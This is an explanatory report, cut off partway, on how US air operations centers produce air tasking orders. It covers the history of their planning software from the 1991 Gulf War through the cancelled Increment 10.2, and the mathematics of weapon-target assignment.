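# Air Operations Center Software and the Automation of Air Tasking Orders

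## What an air tasking order is and how it is made

An air tasking order (ATO) is an air commander's order assigning missions to aircraft throughout a theater of operations, usually covering 24 hours. It lists who flies each mission, in what aircraft, against which target, at what time, and with what support from tankers, jammers and other aircraft. Squadrons use it to plan their flights, and ground and naval commanders build their own plans around it. US forces and their coalition partners write the order in an air operations center (AOC). Each order takes about three days to prepare, and staffs have used specialized software to prepare them since at least the 1991 Gulf War.

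Two public documents describe the process in detail. One is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Air Operations* (2019), the doctrine that all the US services share. The other is the U.S. Air Force's *Operational Procedures-Air Operations Center (AOC)/Operations Center (OC)* (2024), a manual that details the duties of individual officers and technicians. Both describe how a center should run in a major campaign. Real centers differ somewhat, because commanders set their own daily schedules, local supplements change the procedures, and a small operation may omit many of the teams.

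### The center, its staff and its authority

The Air Force has 21 air operations centers, and hundreds or even thousands of people use the software in them, according to *Kessel Run Launches Program for ‘Next-Gen’ Air Operations Center*, a February 2026 news report in Air & Space Forces Magazine. A colonel normally commands each center and keeps it running, but the authority to send aircraft on missions belongs to the air component commander, the officer who commands the joint or coalition air forces in the theater.

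The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* explains that the air component commander has administrative authority over Air Force personnel under US law, and operational authority delegated by the joint force commander, who commands the land, sea and air forces of the whole operation. The delegated authority covers aircraft that the Army, Navy, Marine Corps and other components make available for joint use, but not aircraft they keep for their own operations. This limit matters when someone wants to divert a mission in flight. The joint force commander usually also makes the air component commander responsible for controlling the airspace and directing air defense.

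The center's commander oversees five divisions, which differ largely in how far ahead they look. The strategy division works more than two days ahead and drafts the guidance that the others start from. The combat plans division takes over about 48 hours before an order goes into effect and turns the guidance into a target list, a plan and finally the ATO. The combat operations division runs the order currently in effect. The intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance division analyzes the enemy and prepares targets, and the air mobility division schedules airlift and refueling. Liaison officers from the other services and from allies work with the divisions, as do lawyers and weather forecasters.

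Most of the software in later sections serves the combat plans division, which has four teams. The targeting effects team ranks the targets. The master air attack plan team decides which aircraft will strike them, with what weapons and when. Its members are mostly majors and lieutenant colonels who between them know the aircraft types in the theater. The command-and-control planning team writes the rules for airspace, radio frequencies and air defense. The ATO production team, largely enlisted technicians under an officer, assembles the order, checks it and sends it out.

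### From guidance to a published order

Joint doctrine divides the tasking cycle into six stages: objectives, effects and guidance; target development; weaponeering and allocation; ATO production and dissemination; execution planning and force execution; and assessment. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say the planning cycle normally takes 72 to 96 hours, and call 72 hours from the first guidance to the start of flying fairly standard.

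Because a new order has to be ready every day and each takes three days to prepare, the staff always work on several at once. In the Joint Chiefs' model schedule, the staff issue guidance for an order three days before the missions are flown, settle the target list two days before, and send the order one day before. They assess the missions the day after. On a Wednesday, then, they assess Tuesday's missions, run Wednesday's, write and send Thursday's order, settle Friday's target list and issue Saturday's guidance. That makes five orders, the number the U.S. Air Force manual also gives. The staff therefore draft Saturday's guidance before they know the results of Thursday's and Friday's strikes.

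Each cycle starts from a longer-term plan, the joint air operations plan. To prepare it, the strategy division compares several courses of action, which are possible ways of reaching the objective that specify what the force will do, why, who will do it, when, where and how. The air component commander selects one and the joint force commander approves it. Within that plan, the daily work begins with apportionment, the decision on how much of the total air effort should go to each purpose, expressed as an order of priority or as percentages. The air component commander recommends a split and the joint force commander decides. The strategy division then writes the air operations directive, which sets out the commander's intent, ranked objectives and tasks for one day's order.

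Target development starts when land, naval and other component commanders, and some national agencies, each submit a target nomination list. The targeting effects team checks every proposed target against the tasks in the directive, the no-strike list and the list of restricted targets. It also considers whether a strike would produce the intended effect and whether anyone could later measure that effect. Targets that pass go into a single ranked list, the draft joint integrated prioritized target list. Planners draw a "cut line" on it where they expect to run out of aircraft. Targets above the line are likely to be struck, but this isn't guaranteed, since weather, a mechanical fault or a more urgent target can still make the aircraft unavailable.

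For each approved target, weaponeering specialists work out where the weapon should hit, which weapon and fuze to use, how likely the strike is to cause the desired damage, and what harm it might do to people and property nearby. Meanwhile, the air component commander converts the apportionment percentages into the number of sorties (single flights by single aircraft) of each aircraft type for each objective. The other components report how many sorties they can spare and what air support they need, normally at least 36 hours before the order takes effect, and the center replies with a message that confirms or changes their figures.

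The master air attack plan (MAAP) matches targets with available aircraft. For every target that the force can reach that day, the MAAP team chooses a combination of aircraft, weapon and time, then adds the refueling, suppression of enemy air defenses, fighter cover and reconnaissance that the strike needs. Planners may start from the draft target list, but they cannot finalize force assignments until the joint force commander has approved the list. Targets that do not fit in the plan go back to the targeting effects team as a separate list. The MAAP team presents the plan to the air component commander in a briefing, often largely graphic, and keeps the same plan in electronic form for export to the software that builds the order.

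The remaining step is production, which is mostly merging and checking. The ATO production team combines the MAAP with the airlift schedule and the plans of other components and allies. It then fills in units, bases, call signs and identification codes from a database of friendly forces. The order also includes missions that the air component commander does not control, so that everyone can see them and keep clear of them.

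Two companion documents go out with the air tasking order. The airspace control order sets routes, altitudes and restricted zones for the period. The special instructions contain standing rules that apply across many missions, including rules of engagement, radio procedures and the steps for reassigning an aircraft in flight. The team sends the package to a fixed list of addressees and confirms receipt where it can. Some bombers based outside the theater may already be in the air by then, so controllers have to update them on the way.

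During execution, responsibility for the order passes from combat plans to combat operations. Assessment takes place during the flying and continues for days or weeks afterwards. Assessors measure separately whether crews carried out their task and whether the task was worth setting. In the Joint Chiefs' example of a campaign for control of the air, the first measure is the share of known enemy missile radars destroyed, and the second is the share of friendly missions that enemy defenses still disrupt. Both kinds of findings inform the next directive.

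### One mission in the order

The order is a long structured message. The invented example below describes one mission in plain words instead of the coded format that the software transmits.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Mission number and type | 1204, interdiction (attack on forces or supplies away from the front) |
| Unit and base | A fighter squadron at Base North |
| Aircraft and call signs | Four F-16s, Hawthorn 11 to 14 |
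| Identification code | A four-digit code that friendly radars can read |
| Primary target | Command bunker, two aimpoints |
| Time on target | 04:15 to 04:20 |
| Secondary target | Ammunition bunker, one aimpoint |
| Weapons | Two 2,000-pound guided bombs per aircraft, fuzed to explode after penetrating |
| Refueling before the strike | Track Elm at 03:30, 24,000 pounds of fuel for the flight |
| Refueling after the strike | Track Oak at 04:55, 16,000 pounds of fuel for the flight |
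| Electronic support | Two jamming aircraft on station from 04:05 to 04:30 |
| Controlling agency | An airborne radar and control aircraft |

Most of these entries depend on others. If a planner delays the strike by half an hour, the jammers will leave before Hawthorn arrives, both refueling times will be wrong, and a corridor that the airspace control order opens for the flight may have closed. Another flight may need the tanker at the new time. A person can trace these links fairly easily for one mission, but a large order contains a great many missions that share the same tankers, jammers and airspace.

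### Who approves what

People in specific roles approve the work at several points. The table follows joint doctrine and the Air Force manual. The report later considers where an automated planner would fit among these approvals.

| Decision or product | Who approves it |
|---|---|
| Apportionment of the air effort | Joint force commander, on the air component commander's recommendation |
| Air operations directive | Air component commander |
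| Draft target list, before submission | Chief of combat plans |
| Final target list | Joint force commander, or a representative such as a targeting board |
| Master air attack plan | Air component commander, after review by the chief of combat plans |
| Airspace control order | Airspace managers, on behalf of the airspace control authority |
| Special instructions | An officer at the level that the center's own procedures set |
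| Strike on a dynamic target | Chief of combat operations, or someone higher if the directive requires it |
| Change to a published ATO | Chief of combat operations or senior offensive duty officer |
| Change to a published airspace control order | Chief of combat operations |
| Diversion of aircraft made available for joint use | Air component commander, who may delegate the power |
| Diversion of aircraft listed only for coordination | Their own component commander, or the joint force commander |

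The table has no row for approval of the finished ATO because the manual's chapters on planning and operations describe no separate step for it. The air component commander approves the MAAP, the production team turns it into an order and checks its quality, and the chief of combat plans is responsible for getting an executable order out on time. The order carries the commander's authority, but the commander judges its substance a step earlier, at the MAAP briefing. The production team or the people who receive the order would have to catch any error introduced during production.

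The approvals also differ in what the approver can realistically examine. A joint force commander deciding on apportionment weighs a few priorities, while an air component commander at a MAAP briefing sees a summary of a whole day's flying and has to trust that the staff have matched fuel, fuzes and timings.

### Late targets and changes to a published order

Everything so far concerns deliberate targeting, in which the staff know of a target early enough to put it into a plan or an ATO. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that still meet the commander's criteria but that the staff identify too late to include, and with planned targets that need adjustment because of changed circumstances. The distinction is about time. The U.S. Air Force warns in its targeting publication against equating deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones, since planners can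 schedule strikes on most mobile targets in the normal cycle.

A time-sensitive target is one that the joint force commander has declared to need an immediate response, because it is fleeting and valuable or because it endangers friendly forces. Such a target may already be in the plan. The same publication gives the example of a bridge that the land commander wants destroyed at a set hour to trap an enemy force, then wants destroyed sooner because the enemy is moving faster than expected.

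The Air Force issued a new edition of its targeting doctrine on 1 May 2026. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026), the revision keeps the six-stage tasking cycle, adds requirements to reduce civilian harm, and stresses that dynamic targeting is a process and not a type of mission. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Smart Book* (2026) lists the six steps of dynamic targeting as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Airmen often call this sequence the kill chain.

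A small group on the operations floor, the dynamic targeting cell, carries a new target through these steps. Suppose that at 03:40 a surveillance aircraft reports a mobile missile launcher near Hawthorn's route. The intelligence team on the floor checks the report against the list of time-sensitive targets, and if sources conflict, the senior intelligence duty officer decides whether to accept the identification. A technician enters the launcher as a track on the shared tactical picture. An attack coordinator looks for aircraft that could reach it at acceptable risk, while a target duty officer works out the weapon, the exact coordinates and the likely harm to anyone nearby. To reduce that harm, the target duty officer may propose a delayed fuze or a particular attack heading. Target technicians make a last check against the rules of engagement. The chief of the cell compares the possible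 courses of action and recommends one to the senior offensive duty officer and the chief of combat operations. The day's directive determines whether the chief of combat operations can approve the engagement or has to take it to a higher officer.

Hawthorn may be a poor choice, even though it is close. Its bombs carry fuzes for a buried bunker, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff caution that staff who redirect a flight must make sure it has the right weapons and fuzes for the new target. Sending Hawthorn would also leave the command bunker standing, and the jammers would have nothing to cover. The cell might therefore pick a more distant flight with more suitable weapons.

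When a flight is given a new task after the order is published, offensive duty officers, each responsible for an aircraft type or a function such as refueling, work out the change. They clear it with the other duty officers, liaison officers, control agencies and wing operations centers that it affects. One passage in the U.S. Air Force manual gives the power to approve the change to the chief of combat operations, while another gives it to either that chief or the senior offensive duty officer. After approval, junior enlisted ATO change technicians type the new tasking into the system, and specialists update the airspace and target entries. A command-and-control duty officer passes the new task to the aircraft or ground station controlling the flight, which relays it to the crew. The commander may also authorize mission commanders in airborne or ground control posts to redirect flights themselves,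 provided that they tell the center.

If a change departs from the air component commander's guidance, or seems to, the chief of combat operations may take it straight to the commander. Using aircraft that another component has kept under its own control requires that component's consent or an order from the joint force commander, however urgent the target. The chief of combat operations must also make sure the staff record every lethal action, so that lawyers can reconstruct the decision afterwards.

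## Air tasking software from the 1991 Gulf War to 2016

The US air staff that went to Saudi Arabia in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, already worked to a daily cycle much like the present one. The U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) gives the timetable they drew up that autumn. Planners met at noon. The air commander approved the division of effort in mid-afternoon, and the Army had until 8 p.m. to submit its target requests. Specialists then picked weapons for each target, and from midnight a night shift matched targets with aircraft. The commander approved the result by 9:30 a.m., the staff sent out the order between noon and 3 p.m., and the flights it covered began at 4 a.m. the next day. Squadrons had 13 to 16 hours to prepare, provided the order reached them promptly.

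### Delivering the 1991 order

The air tasking order in the 1991 Gulf War ran to 600 pages, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How to Command and Control a War*. Even the order for 1 December 1990, before the fighting started, went out as a message in 37 sections. The plan behind the wartime order was much shorter. *An Independent Evaluation of Information Systems Support* (Kincaid and Poligala, 1993), a master's thesis by two Air Force captains, quotes a Pentagon report that gives the first day's master attack plan as 21 pages. Most of the order's length came from the details crews needed to fly the missions.

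The staff built and sent the order with the Computer Assisted Force Management System (CAFMS), a program for writing and reviewing mission schedules. Few bases had terminals at first, so the staff also sent the order by modem over secure telephones and through a secure Saudi fax network. On 21 August the director of operations, Colonel James Crigger, asked for small jets to fly copies to several bases, and these flights continued as a backup throughout the war. According to the Pentagon report, an order sent at high priority still took hours to reach its hundreds of addressees, and couriers often delivered it on diskettes.

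Aircraft carriers had the most trouble receiving the order because they had no CAFMS terminals. According to the U.S. Air Force survey, the Navy tried at least five ways of getting it. The Pentagon's ordinary message network was too slow. The order was too long for the military's worldwide command network, which also had an unreliable satellite link. Relaying the file through the Pentagon took too long, and so did converting it to the Navy's message format and punching it onto paper tape. The fastest method was to fly a copy to the ship on an S-3, a carrier-based jet.

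The Air Force and Navy could have avoided much of this. In 1989 they had installed CAFMS on the command ship USS Mount Whitney and sent it a 1,000-sortie order by satellite without trouble. But neither service then wanted the system on other ships, and the Navy trained nobody to use it. During the war the carriers also failed to set aside a suitable satellite channel for the order.

Late delivery of the air tasking order changed how the air commander could use the Navy. Some strike leaders learned their confirmed tanker tracks and times only a few hours before they had to brief their pilots. Planners avoided changing Navy missions once they had written the plan, so most short-notice changes went to land-based aircraft. Personnel on the Red Sea carriers became proficient at reading the order's unfamiliar format, while those on the Persian Gulf carriers struggled with it throughout and eventually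 began working outside the system.

### Workarounds

Other users worked around the process. In an interview published after the war in Proceedings, a naval journal, a Marine described "a system that gamed the ATO process," in which the Marines wrote enough flexibility into their entries that their commander could do whatever he wanted on the day. The Navy at first listed only what it meant to fly, and later copied the Marines. An order written this way is easier to work with, but other readers can learn less from it about what will actually be in the air.

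The best-known planning group of the war also worked outside the software, for secrecy. Officers in a closed cell nicknamed the Black Hole planned the offensive against Iraq while the rest of the staff prepared to defend Saudi Arabia. In late August 1990, they typed their first order on personal computers, printed it after hours on the production team's printers and sent it by hand to trusted officers. Personal computers filled gaps elsewhere too. A press account quoted by Kincaid and Poligala describes the theater's logistics report as a Lotus 1-2-3 spreadsheet that staff sent between headquarters.

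Staff did the planning itself on paper. Colonel Jon Krenkel, who later ran an Air Force laboratory for command software, recalled "grease pencils, maps on boards and yellow stickies" in the Gulf and again in the Balkans, followed by a lot of error-prone typing (Route Fifty, *Service takes aim with air-planning app*, 2003). His colleague, Lieutenant Colonel Doug Combs, said that plotting the targets on a plastic overlay often took hours (Route Fifty, *Battle-tested*, 2003). Both men were promoting a replacement, and Krenkel did not say how many people the old method had needed.

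### From CTAPS to TBMCS

The first replacement was the Contingency Theater Automated Planning System (CTAPS), a portable network of workstations linking databases of aircraft, weapons, terrain and targets. CAFMS was one of its several modules. The military began using a test version in 1993, and by early 1998 every carrier air wing had terminals that could receive the order by satellite, according to Route Fifty's *DOD task order system is ready for Iraq air strikes* (1998). These terminals largely solved the delivery problem of 1991.

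CTAPS did not handle wing operations or intelligence, for which the Air Force had separate systems. In 1995 the Air Force gave Lockheed Martin a five-year, $150 million contract to combine all three in the Theater Battle Management Core System (TBMCS). In early 1998 officials expected to test TBMCS that September and release it soon afterwards, but it did not reach the field until more than two years later.

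Collens (2005), in *Theater Battle Management Core System*, explains why. Collens worked at MITRE, a nonprofit that did engineering work on the program. The Air Force wanted to move quickly, so it dropped military standards, reduced its own oversight and made Lockheed responsible for the performance of the whole system. It also skipped the usual document of operational requirements, assuming that the requirements for the older systems would suffice. TBMCS had 76 applications, 64 connections to outside systems and more than five million lines of code. About 90 percent of it consisted of products that the government supplied or that other firms had made, so Lockheed was responsible for software that it could neither choose nor change.

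Within months of the award, the government also diverted Lockheed to repair and field CTAPS. That work used 70 percent of the TBMCS budget and put the program three years behind schedule.

TBMCS failed its first operational test in March 1999. Users then required it to carry over only five functions from the older systems. Testers suspended a second attempt in January 2000 when they found a fault that earlier trials had missed because nobody had run the system at the tempo of a real daily cycle. The system passed in July 2000, and the Air Force approved it for fielding that October. Collens acknowledges that pressure to field the system had led to looser test criteria, so the pass is weaker evidence than it might seem.

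Later versions of TBMCS did better. According to Nextgov's *Air combat C2 made easier* (2002), a Pentagon board made TBMCS the official system for all US commanders conducting air operations in late 2002. In *Theater Battle Management Core System (TBMCS)*, the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who reports to Congress on whether systems work in realistic use, judged the version tested in February 2005 effective, suitable and survivable.

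### The MAAP toolkit and what stayed manual

TBMCS helped staff write, check, change and distribute an order. The master air attack plan (MAAP) team still made the decisions that went into the order, and the Air Force developed a separate program for them, the MAAP toolkit. It replaced the wall map with a screen showing the battlefield, the target list and the aircraft and munitions available. Planners dragged aircraft and weapons into a strike package and assigned it to a target. The software drew its data directly from existing databases, which removed much of the typing. Planners for Afghanistan began using it in December 2002.

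Krenkel claimed, based on a 2002 exercise in Nevada, that the toolkit halved the time needed and reduced the number of people. The old process took 24 hours, 12 for the attack plan and 12 for producing the order. By the end of the exercise, the teams were finishing in about eight. Part of that gain came from doing the two jobs at the same time, which by itself would cut the process to 12 hours. The further reduction of four hours is a better guide to what the software contributed, though an exercise is an easier setting than a war.

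A planner using the toolkit still chose each pairing of aircraft and target. *Dynamic Air Battle Planning* (2006), a technical brief on a proposed successor, describes the process of that time as routine but "manually intensive". The software could check whether a proposed mission was valid, but not whether a different plan would use the same aircraft better. Researchers working on automatic planning were trying to find those better plans.

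Staff also still had to move data between programs themselves. Long after TBMCS entered service, producing an order usually took dozens of people working on unconnected systems, according to *AFCENT Can Now Generate Air Tasking Orders in the Cloud*, an Air & Space Forces Magazine report on KRADOS, the suite that eventually replaced TBMCS at one center.

### Increment 10.2

By the 2010s TBMCS was part of Increment 10.1 of the air operations center weapon system, a package of 43 applications from many military offices. The applications had become harder to connect and to secure against cyberattack, and the Air Force believed it could not maintain the package indefinitely. In 2007 it chose a successor, Increment 10.2, which was to join 48 applications into one system. Data would pass between them automatically, so staff would no longer have to look it up in one system and send it to another.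 Northrop Grumman won a $119.7 million contract for the work, according to DefenseMirror's *Northrop Grumman Wins 119M Contract for Weapon System from US DoD*.

The Department of Defense Inspector General's *A Critical Change to the Air Operations Center–Weapon System Increment 10.2 Program* (2017) is the fullest public account of what went wrong. The table shows how the Air Force's cost estimates changed between 2013, when full development began, and 2016.

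| Type of cost | 2013 estimate | 2016 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Research, development and testing | $375 million | $745 million |
| Procurement | $439 million | $434 million |
| Operation and support | $1,896 million | $2,396 million |
| Total | $2,710 million | $3,575 million |

The date for deciding on full deployment slipped from January 2017 to December 2019. The Department of Defense Inspector General found that Air Force officials had underestimated the program's complexity. The program office did not maintain the 48 applications and could not alter them directly, so it could not quickly fix the faults that appeared when it connected them. Northrop Grumman had too few people with the right skills, beginning with 9 and building up slowly to 40. It also gave cybersecurity too little priority and assembled each version of the software by a slow manual process that introduced errors. The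 government formally warned the company in September 2014 and September 2015, and the company satisfied neither warning.

In 2016 the Air Force reorganized the program, took over integrating the applications, scheduled more frequent tests and told Congress that upgrading 10.1 instead would cost more and take longer. The Inspector General was satisfied enough with these steps to make no recommendations in May 2017. By then the program had already run out of money. Lawmakers had declined to shift funds to it, and the Air Force had announced a stop-work order in April, according to Defense News' *Air Force cancels Air Operations Center 10.2 contract, starts new Pathfinder effort* (2017). On 13 July 2017 the Air Force canceled the contract and turned to the Pentagon's innovation unit for a faster approach. The centers kept Increment 10.1, which included TBMCS.

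### Two explanations

In a later budget document, the U.S. Air Force attributed the cancellation to acquisition methods that left years between the start of work and the first delivery. Its remedy was to adopt commercial practice and deliver software in small steps.

That diagnosis fits 10.2 well but TBMCS less well. The Air Force tried to buy TBMCS quickly, with commercial practices, light oversight and delivery in increments, and it failed its first test. Collens concluded that delivering in stages works only if the developers first settle what the system must do and establish a stable version to build on. He also warned against holding a contractor responsible for components it does not control. Two years after he published this, the Air Force chose 10.2, which depended on 48 applications outside the program's control. The Air Force bought the two systems in different ways, but both depended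 on components outside the program's control, which suggests that speed of purchase was not the main cause.

Other critics thought the daily cycle was the real obstacle. In *Rethinking the Air Operations Center*, an Air University study, Sink accepted that faster data would make a center more efficient but argued that its "basic structure requires overhaul". Sink proposed keeping more aircraft on alert or in reserve, letting crews plan in flight, and giving some units a task and the commander's intent while leaving the details to them. Chapman reached a compatible conclusion in *Organizational Concepts*. Sending live information to cockpits gave commanders more freedom to change the current day's missions, but the tasking process still depended heavily on human work, which limited how far decision times could fall.

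Kincaid and Poligala also noted that the Air Force prefers to plan centrally, while the Navy leaves more to local commanders, and that CTAPS had the Air Force's preference built into it. They recommended giving the other services a say in the software and training them to use it. This would make a central order easier to share while keeping planning just as centralized.

RAND's *Evolution of the Air Campaign Planning Process* drew on observations of exercises and a review of the Gulf War, and recommended changing the process and CTAPS together. According to a summary reproduced by the bookseller Menrva Books, the changes were expected to cut production time from 48 hours to 24.

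The timetables partly support the critics of the cycle. In September 1990 Crigger wrote that poor communications largely determined his deadlines for target requests, because the finished order took so long to distribute. Satellite delivery later removed most of that delay. Yet the 1990 schedule ran 40 hours from the first planning meeting to the start of flying, while the Joint Chiefs' 2019 doctrine treats 72 hours from first guidance to flying as standard. The two counts start at slightly different points, so they do not prove that planning became slower, but they make it hard to argue that 25 years of software had shortened the cycle. No center ever used 10.2 in operations, so it is impossible to say whether it would have done so.

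## Computing a strike plan: the assignment problem and its limits

Planners using the MAAP toolkit still had to decide which aircraft to send against each target. Mathematicians have studied that decision since the late 1950s as the weapon-target assignment problem. Most of their work is about missile defense, where the weapons are interceptors and the targets are incoming missiles. The same math describes an air attack if each weapon is a sortie.

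### The formula and an example

The planner looks for the assignment of sorties to targets that will

minimize Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Here i indexes the sorties and j indexes the targets. Vⱼ is the value of target j, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that sortie i destroys target j if it goes there. The planner controls only xᵢⱼ, which is 1 if sortie i goes to target j and 0 otherwise.

The term 1 − pᵢⱼ is the probability that the target survives the sortie. The exponent is 1 for a sortie sent to that target, which leaves the term unchanged, and 0 for a sortie sent elsewhere, which turns the term into 1 so the sortie has no effect. Πᵢ multiplies these terms over all the sorties, giving the probability that the target survives the whole attack. Multiplying by Vⱼ gives the expected value left at that target, and Σⱼ adds this up over all the targets. In the basic version every sortie must go to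 exactly one target, though other versions let the planner hold some back.

Suppose there are two sorties and two targets, with these chances of success:

| Sortie | Against target 1 (worth 10) | Against target 2 (worth 6) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Sortie A is better than B against both targets, but the best plan sends A to target 2, the less valuable one, and B to target 1. B is a passable substitute for A against target 1 but nearly useless against target 2. This plan leaves an expected value of 10 × 0.4 + 6 × 0.3 = 5.8, while sending A to target 1 and B to target 2 leaves 10 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.8 = 6.8. Sending both sorties to target 1 also leaves 6.8, and sending both to target 2 leaves 11.44.

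Now suppose the force loses a tanker, and B can reach only target 2. If the planner changes only B's mission, both sorties attack target 2 and the expected value left is 11.44. Moving A to target 1 lowers it to 6.8, so the loss of the tanker changes both missions even though A never needed it.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that sorties fail independently. The blog post *Missile Defense is NP-Complete* gives the counterexample of interceptors that all rely on one radar, which mistakes a decoy for a warhead. In an air attack, the shared error could be a wrong set of coordinates. If A and B both attacked target 1, the formula would put the chance that both fail at 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 percent. If their shared coordinates were wrong one time in ten, that chance would be at least 10 percent, however many sorties were sent to those coordinates.

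### Why the problem is hard

With 20 sorties and 20 targets there are about 10²⁶ possible plans. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about three billion years.

A problem with a huge number of possibilities can still be easy to solve. If every pairing of a sortie with a target had a fixed score, and the scores simply added up, the Hungarian algorithm would find the best one-to-one matching in a number of steps that grows only with the cube of the problem's size (Autenrieb and Ostermann, 2025, *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*). But the product in the assignment formula makes a sortie's contribution depend on what else is attacking the same target, so a pairing has no fixed score.

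Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that the problem is NP-complete. Nobody has found a method that solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, and a fast method for any one of these problems would provide a fast method for all of them.

*Weapon-target assignment problem*, a post on a mathematics blog, gives a short alternative proof. It starts from the problem of deciding whether some of the whole numbers in a list multiply to exactly b, which is known to be NP-complete, and converts any instance of it into a strike-planning problem with two targets of equal value.

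If the list is 2, 3 and 5, and b is 6, each target is worth 30, the product of the list. Each number becomes a sortie that a target survives with a probability of one over that number, so the probabilities are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/5. The proof adds two more sorties. A target survives the first with a probability of b divided by twice the product of the list, which is 1/10 here, and the second with a probability of 1 divided by 2b, which is 1/12. The problem is then to decide whether any plan leaves an expected surviving value of 1 or less.

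If both extra sorties go to the same target, the other target keeps a value of at least 1 whatever else attacks it, so the total is more than 1. A good enough plan must therefore send them to different targets. Let z be the product of the numbers whose sorties go to the same target as the first extra sortie. The total value left is ½(b/z + z/b), which equals 1 when z equals b and is more than 1 otherwise. Sending sorties 2 and 3 with the first extra sortie makes z equal to 6 and leaves exactly 1. Sending only sortie 5 with it makes z equal to 5 and leaves about 1.017. So finding a good enough plan is the same as solving the puzzle.

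Every sortie in this proof is equally effective against both targets, so the only difficulty is dividing the force between them. The proof is also about finding the exact optimum in the hardest cases. A planner would accept 1.017 instead of 1, since the probabilities are only estimates.

### How computers solve it

An exact method must prove that no better plan exists. Branch and bound does this by first allowing fractions of a sortie, which makes the problem easier and gives a limit on how good any real plan could be. It then splits the problem into cases and discards each case whose limit is worse than a plan already found. The method is slow when applied directly to the assignment formula because these limits are too loose to discard many cases.

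*On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues, 2026) compares ways around this. One is to take logarithms, which turns the product into a sum, and approximate the remaining curve with a few straight segments. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of problem for which good commercial solvers exist.

Another approach assigns whole packages of sorties instead of single pairings. In the example, target 1's remaining value is 10 if nobody attacks it, 2 if A does, 4 if B does and 0.8 if both do. The figures for target 2 are 6, 1.8, 4.8 and 1.44. The computer chooses one package for each target without using any sortie twice, and the total remaining value is the sum of the figures for the chosen packages. But each extra sortie doubles the number of packages, so 20 sorties give more than a million for every target. Column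 generation avoids listing them all. The program solves the problem with a few packages and uses the solution to assign a value to each sortie. It then looks for new packages that are worth more than the combined value of their sorties, and repeats the process until it finds none.

Exact methods can now handle much larger problems than they could two decades ago. *Exact and Heuristic Methods for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem* (Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues, 2003) gave methods that could find the best plan for up to 80 weapons and 80 targets, and nearly the best for 200 of each. *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut* (Bertsimas and Paskov, 2025) used column generation to handle 10,000 of each on a laptop.

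Pytlak and colleagues ran that method on a desktop computer and solved a problem with 10,000 targets and 10,000 weapons in about three minutes. The ratio of weapons to targets also affected the time. With 5,000 targets, the method took 22 seconds for 5,000 weapons and almost 20 minutes for 7,500. A problem with 500 on one side and 1,000 on the other, which is closer to the scale of a day's air tasking order, took less than a second. Computing time is therefore no longer much of an obstacle to solving the formula itself.

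Pytlak and colleagues found it much easier to add constraints to the version with straight segments, although it was slower than the fastest method and took about two seconds on the same problem. That version may well be more useful to a planning staff when a plan has many constraints.

Other methods give up the guarantee of finding the best plan. In an auction algorithm, each interceptor bids for targets and exchanges bids with its neighbors until they agree on an assignment. Autenrieb and Ostermann note that this suits forces with unreliable communications, because no central computer needs all the data. Heuristics, or rules of thumb, start from a reasonable plan and repeatedly swap assignments, or combine parts of many plans, as genetic algorithms do. They can be quick and flexible, but they usually cannot show how far a plan falls short of the best.

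Plans also have to change as results come in. Pytlak and colleagues tested a method that plans several rounds of attack, carries out only the first, checks which targets survived and replans the rest. In simulations with 400 weapons and 400 targets, three rounds left about half as much target value surviving as a single attack. With 100 weapons and 200 targets, the gain was at most 4 percent. Checking results saves weapons that would otherwise go to targets already destroyed, but a force with too few weapons rarely sends several to one target.

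In these simulations, no new targets appeared after the first round, and the attacker knew exactly which targets had survived. A dynamic targeting cell deals mainly with new targets, and assessment in a real campaign can take days or weeks.

### What the formula leaves out

A mission in the MAAP, such as the invented Hawthorn flight, also needs tankers, jammers, airspace and a time on target. Planners can write many of these needs as constraints. If yⱼ is 1 when jammers cover target j and 0 when they don't, the constraint xᵢⱼ ≤ yⱼ prevents any sortie from being assigned to target j without jammers. Setting xᵢⱼ to 0 for every sortie i keeps a no-strike target j out of the plan.

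Each part of the plan also involves judgments that a formula does not settle. The table gives some examples.

| Part of the plan | What a formula can state | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Refueling | A tanker cannot give out more fuel than it carries | How much fuel to keep back for emergencies and late targets |
| Escorts and jamming | No sortie attacks a defended target without support | How much risk to the crew the target justifies |
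| Timing | The attack falls while the jammers are on station | Whether surprise is worth attacking before all the support is ready |
| Airspace | Flights stay a set height or time apart | Whether to close a corridor that the artillery also wants |
| Legal limits | No sortie goes to a target on the no-strike list | Whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive for the military advantage |
| Commander's intent | Each objective receives its share of the sorties | Whether a plan that meets every number serves the purpose of the day |

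The formulas in the middle column are harder to handle than the original one because they link missions. Autenrieb and Ostermann point out that most practical methods score each pairing independently, which ignores shared fuel and the risk of collision. A mixed-integer program can include these links, but its running time grows quickly with the size of the problem. Refueling alone is a large enough task that the Air Force has separate software for planning tankers.

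Some judgments can move into the middle column once someone has made them. A commander might require a higher officer's approval for any strike expected to cause more than a set number of civilian casualties, and a computer can apply that rule to every target. But the commander then makes the judgment for cases that nobody has seen yet.

Intent is also easy to leave out by accident. The basic formula has no penalty for using a weapon, so the forces in Pytlak and colleagues' simulations had used every weapon by the end, even when almost no targets remained. A human planner would keep some back for the next day without being told to. Pytlak and colleagues suggest adding the cost of each weapon to the formula, but somebody would still have to decide what a weapon is worth compared with a target.

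### Who sets the values

The formula also needs a numerical value for every target, which the tasking process does not clearly provide. The approved target list ranks the targets but does not show how much more one is worth than the next.

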